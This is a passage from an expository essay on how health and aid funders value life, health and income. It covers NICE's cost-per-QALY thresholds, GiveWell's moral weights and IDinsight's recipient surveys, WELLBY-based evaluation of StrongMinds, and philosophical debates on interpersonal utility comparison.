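The higher limit on cost per QALY, which used to be £20,000 to £30,000, will soften the effect for some drugs. Among the drugs that don't lengthen life, the typical one became 59% more expensive per QALY. One that used to cost £20,000 per QALY would now cost about £31,800, which is within the new range. One that used to cost £30,000 would now cost about £47,700 and probably be refused unless the company lowered its price. The cost per QALY of a typical cancer drug fell by 12%, so one that used to cost £39,000, well above the old limit, would now cost about £34,300 and could be accepted.

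## Who decides how much aid recipients value life, health and income?

NICE's new values come from people in Britain, who pay for the health service and use it. International charities, by contrast, spend one group's money on another, often without asking the recipients how much they value a longer life compared with a higher income. GiveWell, an American organisation that researches charities and directs donations to those it thinks do the most good, has tried several ways of answering that question. It committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and could pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

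GiveWell compares programmes using *moral weights*, numbers for how much one kind of benefit is worth relative to another. Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1. Consumption is roughly what the person spends plus the food they grow. GiveWell (2025) published its current weights and said it doesn't consider its approach satisfactory.

| Benefit | Moral weight |
|---|---|
| Doubling one person's consumption for a year | 1 |
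| Preventing a year of healthy life lost to illness | 2.3 |
| Preventing the death of a newborn | 84 |
| Preventing the death of a five-year-old | 134 |
| Preventing the death of a forty-year-old | 86 |

GiveWell derives its weight for illness from its weights for death. It divides the value of preventing a death by the number of years the person had left, then averages the results for ages ten and over to get 2.3 units per year. A year with a condition counts for a fraction of that, depending on the condition's severity, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Clubfoot in both feet has a severity of 0.237, so curing a child of it for 50 years is worth 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 27 units. If GiveWell's weights for death are twice as high as they should be, its value for curing clubfoot is also twice as high as it should be.

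### Cash or malaria medicine?

GiveDirectly is a charity that sends poor African families about $1,000 each to spend as they like. In GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024), the researchers estimate what $1 million would do in Rwanda. The extra consumption is worth 5,736 units to the recipients and another 3,630 to their neighbours, who benefit when recipients spend the money locally. That makes 9,366 units. Suppose that $1 million of malaria medicine would instead prevent the deaths of 150 young children. If *w* is the weight for a child's death, the medicine does more good whenever

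150*w* > 9,366, or *w* > 62.

In early 2019 GiveWell's weight was 48, which favours the cash. By the end of that year it was 100, which favours the medicine.

The example leaves out smaller benefits, such as the deaths that cash prevents and the higher earnings of children who escape malaria. It also uses GiveWell's recent estimate of how much good cash does. Until 2024, that estimate was less than a third as high, which would have put the break-even weight at about 19, so the medicine would have been the better choice even at a weight of 48. The weights mattered less under that estimate, which may be why GiveWell found in 2019 that other plausible weights would hardly have changed its grants.

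### The staff's answer

GiveWell used to ask its own staff for moral weights and use the median. Some staff considered how many years a person had left, how much grief a death causes, or how much people earn at different ages. In early 2019 this method produced a weight of 48 for preventing a child's death and 85 for preventing an adult's.

The staff knew the research and how GiveWell would use their answers, but they had limited insight into life in extreme poverty. The weights also changed as staff joined and left, so a charity's rating could fall because someone had resigned.

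### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

In 2019 GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people like those GiveWell tries to help. IDinsight interviewed 1,820 people from poor households in Ghana and Kenya, whose consumption averaged about $300 a year. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods to Benefit–Cost* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44% could read and write.

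Some of the questions were about willingness to pay. Interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in 1,000 people over ten years, and a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. They asked people how much they would pay for the medicine, in instalments, for themselves and for one of their children. For children under five, the average was $204. The medicine would prevent one death on average for every 200 children who took it, so GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) puts the value of a young child's life at 200 × $204, or about $40,800. Dividing that by $286, the estimated cost of doubling a poor person's consumption for a year, gives a moral weight of 143.

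Interviewers also asked people to choose between programmes for their community. One programme might save six children and give $1,000 each to five families, while the other might save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. If someone kept choosing to save the extra child, the interviewer offered more cash, up to $10 million.

| Source of the weights | Child under five | Older person |
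|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, early 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| Willingness to pay | 143 | 118 |
| Choices for the community | 318 | 167 |
| GiveWell, from November 2019 | 100 | 100 |

IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* combines the methods into central estimates of $65,906 for a young child's life and $40,721 for an older person's, which correspond to weights of about 230 and 142. For both age groups, GiveWell's new weight was just over a quarter of the way from its staff's figure to IDinsight's. GiveWell chose a round number that treated all deaths equally, rather than calculating the weights from that fraction, and said that other arguments had also persuaded it to value health more.

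### Why GiveWell moved only part of the way

Many respondents found the risks hard to understand. Only 34% knew at first that a road with a 1 in 100 risk of death is more dangerous than one with a 2 in 1,000 risk. IDinsight calculated willingness to pay without the roughly 37% of respondents who failed easier questions.

Those who remained still offered too little extra for larger reductions in risk. Redfern and colleagues compared people first asked about a reduction of 5 in 1,000 with people first asked about 10 in 1,000. The second group offered only 48% more for twice the reduction. The smaller reduction therefore implied a value of about $90,000 per life and the larger one about $67,000, in dollars adjusted for local prices. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay. Similarly, people once offered nearly the same amount to save 2,000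 birds as to save 200,000. If IDinsight had based its estimates on much larger reductions in risk, it would probably have found a much lower value of life.

The choices between programmes avoid small probabilities, and 88% of respondents passed the comprehension tests for them. But people may have worried about seeming callous if they chose cash over saving a child. GiveWell also points out that poor families usually pay little for preventive medicine, which suggests that they value health less than they told the interviewers. That evidence is weak too, because a family may not believe that the medicine works.

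### People who refuse to trade

About 38% of respondents always chose to save the extra child, whatever sum the interviewer offered. Another 8% always chose the cash, and 54% switched to cash once the sum was large enough. A woman in Migori, Kenya, explained that life "cannot be valued using cash". Others rejected the cash because they doubted it would reach people or that families would use it well, so their answers are little evidence of how they value life.

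Suppose an interviewer asks five villagers how many years of doubled consumption would be worth as much as a child's life. Three say 30, 50 and 80, and two say no number would be enough.

| How to combine the answers | Value of a child's life |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | Infinite |
| Median | 80 |
| Average, counting each refusal as 1,000 | 432 |
| Average, counting each refusal as 35,000 (about $10 million) | 14,032 |
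| Average, leaving out the refusals | 53 |

The capped average mostly reflects the cap. With a cap of 1,000, the two people who refused contribute 93% of the total, so a researcher who picks a different cap gets a different value of life. Leaving out those who refused gives a plausible number but ignores two of the five people. The median is better because it counts everyone and needs no cap, but it is no longer finite if one more person refuses. The median would be finite in Kenya, where 24% of respondents refused, but not in Ghana, where 52% did.

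The answer also depends on which benefit is given the value 1. If it is a child's life instead, the villagers' opinions stay the same, but a year of doubled consumption is now valued at 1/30, 1/50, 1/80, 0 and 0. The average is about 1/76, so a child's life is worth about 76 such years, and the problem of infinity disappears. But anyone who always chose cash would now make the average infinite.

IDinsight used a statistical model that assumes everyone makes the same underlying trade-off, with some random variation in their answers. The model produces a finite number, but it misdescribes a population in which some people refuse $10 million and others accept a few thousand dollars. The estimated value of a child's life was about $14,500 in Kenya and $201,000 in Ghana, equivalent to moral weights of about 51 and 700. The margins of error were larger than the estimates, so neither figure is reliable.

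### Seventy donors

GiveWell wanted separate weights for newborns, toddlers and older children, but the survey's results for narrow age groups made little sense. For example, respondents seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds far more than six- or nine-year-olds. So in 2020 GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors which deaths they would rather prevent. To set how the value of preventing a death varies with age, GiveWell (2020) gave 60% of the weight to the donors' answers, 30% to years of life lost (how much longer each person could have expected to live), and 10% to the earlier weights of one employee whose views were close to the staff median.

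The survey in Ghana and Kenya entered this mixture only indirectly, through years of life lost, which GiveWell used partly as a stand-in for it because the two patterns looked broadly similar. GiveWell never asked the donors about income, so their 60% share didn't apply to the trade-off between lives and income. It kept the 2019 trade-off by scaling the new weights so that a malaria death under five and one at an older age averaged 100. This gave 117 for the younger group and 83 for the older one, which GiveWell later revised to 116 and 73 when it got better data on the ages at which people die of malaria. The new weights made life-saving charities look 4% to 13% more cost-effective compared with cash.

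GiveWell says the donors' answers gave it the most plausible age pattern and helped it check that donors would understand what their money was buying. It admits that the donors were mostly men and knew little about recipients' lives. Donors' right to choose how their own money is spent doesn't make them good judges of how a death at five or at forty affects a Kenyan family. There is a stronger case for asking them about newborns, because none of GiveWell's other sources distinguished a death in the first days of life from one at age one.

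### San Franciscans as judges

Before the full survey, GiveWell asked IDinsight how it would use the results. In IDinsight's *Question response*, Dan Stein replied that he didn't consider San Franciscans, himself included, "viable arbiters" of the trade-off between life and money for poor Africans. He thought no amount of research or philosophy would change that. He wanted the recipients' opinions and said he would adopt them almost completely.

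Stein considered the alternatives worse. He doubted that people think about their risk of death when they buy a water filter, so the price they pay can't show how they value their lives. He also rejected extrapolating from rich countries to people far poorer than anyone in the original studies. Redfern and colleagues' calculations support this second objection, because three standard ways of extrapolating gave values of about $14,000, $76,000 and $121,000 for a life in their sample.

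His other argument was that rich countries already make life-or-death decisions using similar surveys, so it would be unfair to demand better evidence from poor ones. People in rich countries make similar mistakes. In some German experiments, up to half of participants compared risks incorrectly. But these mistakes might equally be a reason to trust rich countries' figures less.

GiveWell replied in 2020 that it didn't "really trust" the survey to give a coherent picture of what people want. The evidence about small risks supports that doubt. GiveWell's objection to the answers of people who valued a life at over $10 million is less convincing. It called those answers unhelpful for allocating resources and said that, if they were right, governments in poor countries should be acting very differently. But the answers could still reflect what people believe, even if they are inconvenient, and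 the governments may be wrong.

Doubts about the survey also don't show that the staff's judgements are better. GiveWell's researchers, who think about small probabilities for a living, wrote that they were "very confused" about how to answer the willingness-to-pay questions. Stein is right that recipients know more about what extra income does for a poor family. But he goes too far in proposing to adopt their answers almost completely, because answers to a question people don't understand won't reveal much of what they know.

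### Can a community decide what a child's life is worth?

Even a perfect survey would not settle how to use the answers. One option is *person-relative* weights, which value each benefit by the preferences of the person who receives it. If a farmer would give up a lot of income for a slightly lower risk of death, GiveWell would then give his safety a high weight. This approach fits well with desire theories of welfare, but it doesn't work for babies, who have no preferences about life and income. The farmer's preference is also about his own income and his own life, so it doesn't settle whether a charity should prevent one death or raise 143 other people's incomes.

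*Community-relative* weights would instead use the preferences of the people around the child. But a child who dies in Ghana doesn't lose more than a child who dies in Kenya because her neighbours are more likely to think life is sacred. When people in the survey chose which age groups to save, so many consistently preferred the young that IDinsight's model gave people over 40 a negative value. Redfern and colleagues found no respondent who argued that older people's lives were bad, and they advise against taking the number literally. Even if everyone in a village did believe that older people's lives were bad, it wouldn't be good for a 50-year-old to die.

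A community's preferences could still matter because villagers may have a right to a say in how outsiders spend money on their village, just as taxpayers may have a right to decide what a health service pays for. That right would be a reason to fund what the villagers choose, even if they were wrong about what a child loses by dying.

GiveWell uses the same weights for everyone and treats people's preferences as one source among several. This makes sense if preferences are evidence of how much good a benefit does. In that case, recipients' answers should count most on subjects they know best, such as how a doubled income changes a family's life. It is less clear that their answers should settle whether life is sacred, because a farmer in Ghana and a donor in California may be equally expert on that question. If there is no fact about how much good a benefit does, GiveWell needs some other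 reason for applying one set of weights to people who disagree.

### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025, GiveWell gave IDinsight about $299,000, mostly to test better ways of asking aid recipients what they value. In *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*, GiveWell estimated a 70% chance that it would later fund a full survey, but only a 15% chance that such a survey would change the weight given to a young child's death by more than half.

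IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes pilots in Kenya and in Uttar Pradesh, India. The researchers had people explain the questions back to the interviewer, gave them time to think, and warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones. They also tried a "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring rule that rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. None of these methods made the answers more consistent than in 2019.

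About a quarter of respondents said that no number of cash transfers would outweigh one more child's life. In 2019, 38% refused to make this trade, but that figure included Ghana, where refusals were most common. The 2019 figure for Kenya alone was 24%, so the lower overall figure doesn't show that people had become more willing to trade.

When the researchers asked how many cash transfers would outweigh treating anaemia in children, many people wouldn't name any number, and nearly everyone refused when the comparison was with giving a young woman access to family planning. Many respondents were probably rejecting the choice itself, perhaps because they thought no one should have to go without contraception. Most people in 2019 would trade a child's life for enough cash, so it is unlikely that nearly everyone places infinite value on contraception. Some of the refusals to trade a child's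 life may have the same explanation.

IDinsight therefore recommends returning to questions about willingness to pay. Its *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that the similarity between the Kenyan results in 2019 and 2025 should increase confidence in that method. The similarity does suggest that the answers aren't random, but people could have misunderstood small risks in the same way both times.

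The same article suggests that GiveWell may be among the most democratic private foundations in the world, and says that the 2019 survey led it to give more to health charities. GiveWell wrote at the time that its new weights had no major effect on that year's recommendations. The survey may have had more influence on later grants, but GiveWell still decides how much weight to give the answers.

IDinsight understood in 2025 that GiveWell was preparing to collect more data on preferences. In July 2026, GiveWell signed contracts for $6 million to $20 million of survey work over three years, some of it with IDinsight. GiveWell's *Survey Delivery Units* (2026) describes these surveys as checks on facts that its grants depend on, such as how long bed nets last, but doesn't announce a new survey of what recipients value.

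### Two weights for the same income

In September 2025, GiveWell (2025) announced that it would judge livelihoods programmes, which aim to raise incomes, as if saving a life were worth about 50 years of doubled consumption instead of 100. It set aside up to $10 million for these programmes in the first year and kept its standard weights for health programmes. It explained that some donors, staff and recipients value income more than its standard weights imply.

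GiveWell had earlier worked out what such a change could do. Suppose a livelihoods programme is 6 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark, an older estimate of the value of cash transfers, and a life-saving programme is 10 times as cost-effective. Doubling the value of income everywhere would raise the livelihoods programme to 12. It would also raise the life-saving programme to 12, because healthier children earn more as adults. But GiveWell now doubles the value only for livelihoods programmes, which would make the scores 12 and 10. The same rise in a young woman's income counts twice as much if it comes from a job scheme as if it comes from avoiding malaria as a child.

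This would be inconsistent if the weights were meant to express one view of what is good for people. It is easier to defend as a way of dividing money between people with different views, which an average can't do. The recipients disagree too. In the 2019 survey, half of those who switched to cash did so at $30,000 or less per life. They and the 8% who always chose cash make up about 35% of respondents. This group valued a young child's life at no more than about 105 years of doubled consumption, less than GiveWell's current 116. The $10 million for livelihoods is under 3% of what GiveWell gave in 2024, which seems little for such a large minority, though some of them would still value a child's life at well above 50 years of doubled consumption.

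## Can happiness scores settle what is good for people?

IDinsight's interviewers asked people in Ghana and Kenya to put a price on small risks of death, and many didn't understand the question. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is much easier, and it doesn't require anyone to weigh a child's life against a sum of money. Researchers can ask this of people who received cash or therapy and of similar people who didn't, then compare their answers.

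This approach uses the *WELLBY*, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises three people from 5 to 6 for two years produces six WELLBYs. The British Treasury has published guidance on using the measure, and the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that recommends charities, ranks them by WELLBYs produced per dollar.

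According to the Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities*, self-reports show what makes a difference to people's lives, not just what they or an evaluator expected would. A depressed woman in Uganda may not know that therapy would help her, and may have nowhere to buy it if she does. Her spending is then poor evidence of how much therapy would help. Her self-reports after therapy don't depend on whether she foresaw the benefit, but they do depend on the question asked, and the analyst still has to convert them into WELLBYs.

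### Satisfaction, happiness or depression?

A mother with a newborn may be exhausted and often miserable, but very satisfied with her life. Her year would rank differently on a survey of mood than on a survey of life satisfaction. Choosing between the surveys comes close to choosing a theory of welfare, and a hedonist would choose the one about mood.

In many trials of therapy, researchers asked neither question and measured symptoms of depression instead. The Institute converts these results by assuming that an improvement of one standard deviation in depression is equivalent to a gain of one standard deviation in life satisfaction. In its early work, it put the standard deviation of life satisfaction at 2.17 points. If therapy improves depression scores by half a standard deviation, the analyst therefore records a gain of about 1.1 points, although nobody in the trial rated their life satisfaction.

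Alex Cohen, a researcher at GiveWell, doubts that depression scores and life satisfaction match so neatly, because someone with no symptoms of depression isn't necessarily completely satisfied with life. In five therapy programmes that the Institute reviewed, measures of wellbeing improved 0.89 times as much as measures of depression. That is a small correction, but it means the analyst is partly guessing how people would have rated their lives.

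### Does a point mean the same to everyone?

If Ana always rates the same quality of life one point higher than Ben does, the difference cancels out when researchers look only at changes. It is a bigger problem if Ana and Ben use different amounts of the scale. If Ana's answers range from 6 to 8 over ups and downs that Ben would rate from 3 to 9, a therapy that does them equal good will seem to produce three times as many WELLBYs for Ben. Therapy could also change how a woman uses the scale, if she starts comparing herself with the others in her group.

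Researchers can look for such differences by having everyone rate the same thing, such as a description of an imaginary person's life. The economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and colleagues reported in 2023 that people's habits in using rating scales carry over from one topic to another. Researchers can therefore correct for these habits, at least in part.

It also matters whether the numbers on a happiness scale are evenly spaced. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) had more than 1,100 British and American adults slide the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they thought the numbers were. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (a single gap accounts for the whole range). The average was about 0.17, so most people's spacing was fairly even.

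Even mildly uneven spacing can affect conclusions. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated about 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing and found that roughly a quarter could change sign under some plausible spacing. This is a worst case, because they looked for the spacing that would most undermine each result. Comparisons of size, such as how much extra income would make up for losing a job, were more fragile than signs. The claim that therapy does five times as much good as cash is also a comparison of size.

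People may also care more about some points on the scale than others, even if the points are evenly spaced. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) offered about 300 British adults choices between a middling life for certain and a gamble on a better or worse one. The typical participant refused a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life but accepted a 1 in 5 chance. If the tipping point was around 1 in 3, falling to the worse life mattered about twice as much as rising to the better one, though both changes were roughly two points. Overall, 79% of participants were averse to such risks.

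If those choices reflect what people value, WELLBYs underrate programmes for the least satisfied people, because they count a rise from 3 to 4 the same as a rise from 8 to 9. But people may just dislike gambling with their lives, and the experiment can't distinguish that dislike from a belief that a one-point gain matters more at the low end of the scale.

### Where does life stop being worth living?

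To count the WELLBYs from saving a life, an analyst also needs a *neutral point*, the score at which living another year is neither good nor bad for a person. Leaving aside the grief of relatives and any discount for an uncertain future, the calculation is:

WELLBYs gained = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × extra years

In an invented case, one charity spends $4,000 to save a man who then lives another 50 years at a satisfaction of 4.5. A second charity provides therapy that produces 30 WELLBYs per $1,000.

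| Neutral point | WELLBYs from saving him | Per $1,000 | Compared with therapy at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 50 = 200 | 50 | Better |
| 2 | 2.5 × 50 = 125 | 31 | About the same |
| 4 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | 6 | Much worse |
| 5 | −0.5 × 50 = −25 | −6 | Saving him does him harm |

The man lives the same 50 years and gives the same answers in every row.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) lists eight survey estimates of the neutral point, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording. In the Institute's own pilot survey, the average answer was 1.26 when it asked at what score life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when it asked where the balance lies between satisfied and dissatisfied. The Treasury's guidance cites 2, from an unpublished study in which 75 people made time trade-offs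 and weren't asked about a wellbeing scale. The lowest estimate comes from 70 people in IDinsight's survey in Ghana and Kenya, who said at what point life would be worse than dying.

Larger surveys would help, but they wouldn't settle where the neutral point lies. The Happier Lives Institute explains that 5 on a 0–10 scale is a natural choice for anyone who thinks welfare is satisfaction, because someone at the midpoint is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. However, many people score below 5, and it is hard to believe that saving their lives is bad for them. A neutral point of 0 avoids this problem but implies that no life can be bad, however agonising, because the scale has no scores below 0. A point in between avoids both results but has little theory behind it.

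The Institute suggests that if satisfaction is what matters, people could perhaps decide their own neutral points. Even then, their answers might not be about their own welfare. A mother who says she would want to go on living at 1 out of 10 may be thinking of her children.

### StrongMinds

In 2023 the Institute and GiveWell disagreed about StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression, mostly in Uganda and Zambia, with group therapy led by trained community workers. Both organisations measured its effects in WELLBYs and compared them with those of GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

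| | Institute, early 2023 | GiveWell, March 2023 | Institute, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WELLBYs per person treated | 10.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 | $44.56 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 62 | 17 | 40 |
| Compared with cash | 7.5 times | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |

The neutral point has no effect on these figures, because they compare two ways of improving lives. The gap in 2023 was almost entirely about facts. Cohen reduced the estimated benefit by 25% because programmes often do worse outside trials, by 20% because patients may tell researchers what they want to hear, and by 15% because studies with good results are more likely to be published. He took off another 20% because the benefits might fade sooner, and made two reductions, of 10% and 20%, for the conversion from depression to satisfaction. Together they leave

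0.75 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.29

of the original benefit. Most of the remaining difference was about families. The Institute thought that each other member of the household gained 38% as much as the patient, while Cohen guessed 15% and assumed smaller households.

Cohen called several of these adjustments subjective. The Happier Lives Institute's *Response to GiveWell’s assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) accepted 5% of the total reduction as clearly supported by evidence. It considered another 45% plausible but of uncertain size, disagreed with 35%, mainly the part about families, and thought the evidence didn't support the other 15%.

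The Institute later moved most of the way towards GiveWell's estimate of the benefit. *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, November 2024) drew on 84 trials of therapy and estimated a benefit of 1.8 WELLBYs per person, the same as GiveWell's figure. The Institute now estimates that each other member of the patient's family benefits 16% as much as the patient. Nearly all of the remaining gap therefore comes from cost. A benefit of 1.8 WELLBYs works out to 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 if the cost per person is $105, and 40 if it is $44.56.

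Even so, GiveWell might not accept 5.3 now. StrongMinds has cut its course from twelve weeks to six and mostly trains other organisations to run it, which may have lowered the benefit as well as the cost. The two organisations also disagreed about several of the steps that led to 1.8, so the match is partly a coincidence.

The most worrying evidence is the only randomised trial of a StrongMinds programme, which Baird and colleagues published as a working paper in 2024 and which found very small effects. If McGuire and colleagues had relied on it alone, they would have estimated that StrongMinds produces 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly fewer than their estimate of 7.55 for cash. They gave it a weight of 20%. The trial tested a pilot for adolescents run by young, inexperienced leaders, 44% of participants never attended a session, and the follow-up overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. These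 are good reasons to discount the result, but they don't show that the usual programme works much better. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) reports that StrongMinds is raising money for another trial, which should be more informative than further argument about the weights.

GiveWell had to make value judgments to compare StrongMinds with bed nets that prevent malaria. Using a neutral point of 0.5, Cohen estimated that extra donations to the Against Malaria Foundation would produce 70 WELLBYs per $1,000, about four times as many as StrongMinds. The Happier Lives Institute replied that this neutral point was among the assumptions most favourable to saving lives. Using its earlier, higher estimate for therapy, the Institute had found that bed nets could be 1.3 times as good as StrongMinds, or StrongMinds could be 12 times as good as bed nets, depending on the neutral point and on how bad death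 is judged to be at different ages.

Part of the comparison is still empirical, because preventing malaria also improves the lives of people who would have survived it. In *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can, which advises donors, updated the Institute's older analysis of bed nets with its newer assumptions and found that nets might do about as well as the Institute's top charities. The Institute replied that there is too little direct evidence of how malaria affects wellbeing. Giving What We Can decided not to rely on the Institute's recommendations yet, but called the decision unusually difficult.

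GiveWell also doubted that recipients would agree with the Institute's early figures, which valued therapy at more than $1,000 in cash to a recipient, though it conceded that people may not know what would make them best off. The newer figures largely remove this objection, since the Institute now credits a $1,000 transfer with 9.2 WELLBYs and therapy with 1.8. But therapy costs $45 to provide, and a $45 gift would produce about 0.4 WELLBYs at the same rate. The figures therefore still imply that therapy does more good than the $45, even though a depressed woman who had to choose might well take the money.

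### Choosing the less happy option

She might take the money because she underestimates how much therapy would help, in which case her later happiness scores would be a better guide than her choice. But she might expect therapy to make her happier and still want the money, perhaps for her daughter's school fees.

Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested whether people make choices like that. In a 2012 article, they described pairs of options and asked people which they would choose and which would make them happier. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Across all the pairs, people chose the option they thought would make them happier in about 83% of cases.

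Carelessness doesn't fully explain the exceptions. People chose the better-paid job more often than they expected it to make them happier. Expected effects on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped explain choices that expected happiness didn't. Poor forecasting can't explain the mismatch, because these people rejected the option they expected to make them happier.

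The choices were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same economists reported a similar pattern in a real one. They studied 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital training programmes to the national matching system. The students' rankings implied quite different trade-offs between features of the programmes, such as prestige, than their forecasts of their own wellbeing did. Forecasts of life satisfaction came closer to the rankings than forecasts of happiness did, which is some support for basing the WELLBY on satisfaction.

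Expected happiness is thus usually a good proxy for what people want, but its errors don't cancel out. An employer who designed jobs only to maximise happiness scores would tend to offer more sleep and less pay than many staff would choose. Health may be another exception. *Health and happiness research topics*, a series of posts on measuring welfare, cites research suggesting that many people value health for its own sake. Patients can also become satisfied with a permanent colostomy bag that almost anyone would choose to avoid.

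A hedonist can accept all this and reply that people sometimes want things that aren't good for them. That may be true, but a satisfaction survey can't establish it. If Ana takes a night job to pay her sister's rent, and her satisfaction falls from 7 to 6 for a year, the analyst will record a loss of one WELLBY for her and perhaps a gain for her sister. Even if that loss accurately measures the job's effect on Ana's welfare, it would be a mistake to tell her that she didn't really want to take it.

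## Does adding up people's values require someone to set the weights?

When Ana takes the night job, a happiness researcher can subtract the point of satisfaction she loses from whatever her sister gains. This makes sense only if a point is worth as much to Ana as to her sister. Anyone who adds up prices, health utilities or votes makes a similar assumption, because different people's preferences have no common unit.

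### A scale without a unit

Suppose Ana and her flatmate Tom are choosing between a concert, a film, a meal and a walk for an evening together. Ana likes the concert best and the film a little, and doesn't care for the meal or the walk. She finds the film as good as a 10% chance of the concert and a 90% chance of the walk, so a standard gamble with the concert at 1 and the walk at 0 puts the film at 0.1. Tom likes the film and the meal equally and doesn't care for the other two.

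| | Concert (A) | Film (B) | Meal (C) | Walk (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0 |

The film wins, but the 0 and the 1 are as arbitrary as the fixed points on a thermometer. The numbers 110, 101, 100 and 100 describe Ana's choices just as well. In general, if utilities *u* fit a person's choices, so do *a* + *bu*, for any number *a* and any positive number *b*.

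Changing *a* adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect which one wins. Adding utilities therefore requires a common unit but no common zero, as Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. The choice of *b* can change the winner. If Ana's utilities count *w* times as much as Tom's, the concert scores *w* and the film scores 0.1*w* + 1, so the concert wins whenever *w* is above about 1.11. We can't learn whether *w* should be above 1.11 by watching Ana and Tom choose for themselves, even between gambles.

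### Robbins and the rich man's pound

In the early 1930s, many English economists thought their science supported taxing the rich to help the poor. They argued that people value an extra pound less as their income rises, so a pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. Moving a pound from the rich man to the poor man would therefore increase total utility, provided that production didn't suffer.

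The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) objected to comparing satisfaction between people. Observers who disagree about whether a man prefers bread to cake can ask him or watch him choose. Neither test can settle whether he gets more satisfaction from his income than his neighbour does, because neither man can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that ranking one person's preference above another's is "essentially normative".

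Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. Robbins thought we might call this hateful but couldn't refute it. Such a claim could greatly change policy. If an extra pound is worth ten times as much to someone on £1,000 a year as to someone on £10,000, there is a case for transferring money from the richer man to the poorer one. But if the richer man belongs to the higher caste and the poorer man to the lower, the richer man's supposed capacity for satisfaction exactly cancels the difference, and the case for the transfer disappears.

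Robbins didn't want economists to stop making such comparisons. In a 1938 comment quoted in Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he accepts the assumption that people have equal capacity for satisfaction, but calls its justification "more ethical than scientific". An economist could still recommend the tax if she stated that assumption.

List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, agrees that observation can't settle these comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He compares the problem to translation, where several incompatible dictionaries might fit everything the speakers of a language say, yet people translate successfully because they follow long-standing conventions about which one to use. People could likewise agree to treat something observable as a sign of utility. Health economists do something like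 this when they count a healthy year the same for a woman who loves her life as for one who is tired of hers. Such a convention makes comparisons possible, but Robbins's main point still holds because people have to choose the convention.

### Imagining being someone else

The economist John Harsanyi thought that Robbins's followers had exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert often has a good idea which friend would enjoy it most. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi proposes that we judge this by imagining ourselves in each person's position, with that person's tastes, and asking which we would prefer. To compare Tom at the concert with Ana at the film, their friend Carla should set aside her own tastes and ask whether she would prefer being at the concert with Tom's indifference to the band or being at the film with Ana's mild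 interest in it.

Harsanyi believed that a single set of psychological laws lies behind these judgements. He wrote a person's utility as V(A, R), where A is the person's situation and R lists the characteristics, such as upbringing and genes, that explain their tastes. V is the same for everybody, but nobody knows it, so Carla has to estimate it and will sometimes be wrong. Harsanyi argued that a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. He admitted that he might never be able to tell whether admirers of very obscure abstract art really enjoyed it or were deceiving themselves.

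The evidence on projection suggests that such errors are common, since people greatly overestimate how similar their relatives are to them. Better information about Ana and Tom might reduce Carla's errors, but two well-informed judges might still disagree.

Some writers have argued that everyone should rank lives alike once the description of each life includes the causes of the person's tastes, because if Carla had Tom's genes and upbringing, she would have his preferences. The philosopher John Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its object. Carla might have preferred a monk's life if she had grown up in a monastery, but it doesn't follow that she now prefers being a monk who grew up in one. If people rank the lives differently, someone has to combine their rankings, and *Aggregating extended preferences* (Lederman and Greaves, 2017) shows that this raises much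 the same problem as combining ordinary preferences.

### Hausman's dilemma

Daniel Hausman raised a different objection in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995). Carla might prefer Tom's life to Ana's because it is nobler, which has nothing to do with who is better off. If she prefers it because she thinks Tom is better off, she must already have compared their welfare in some other way.

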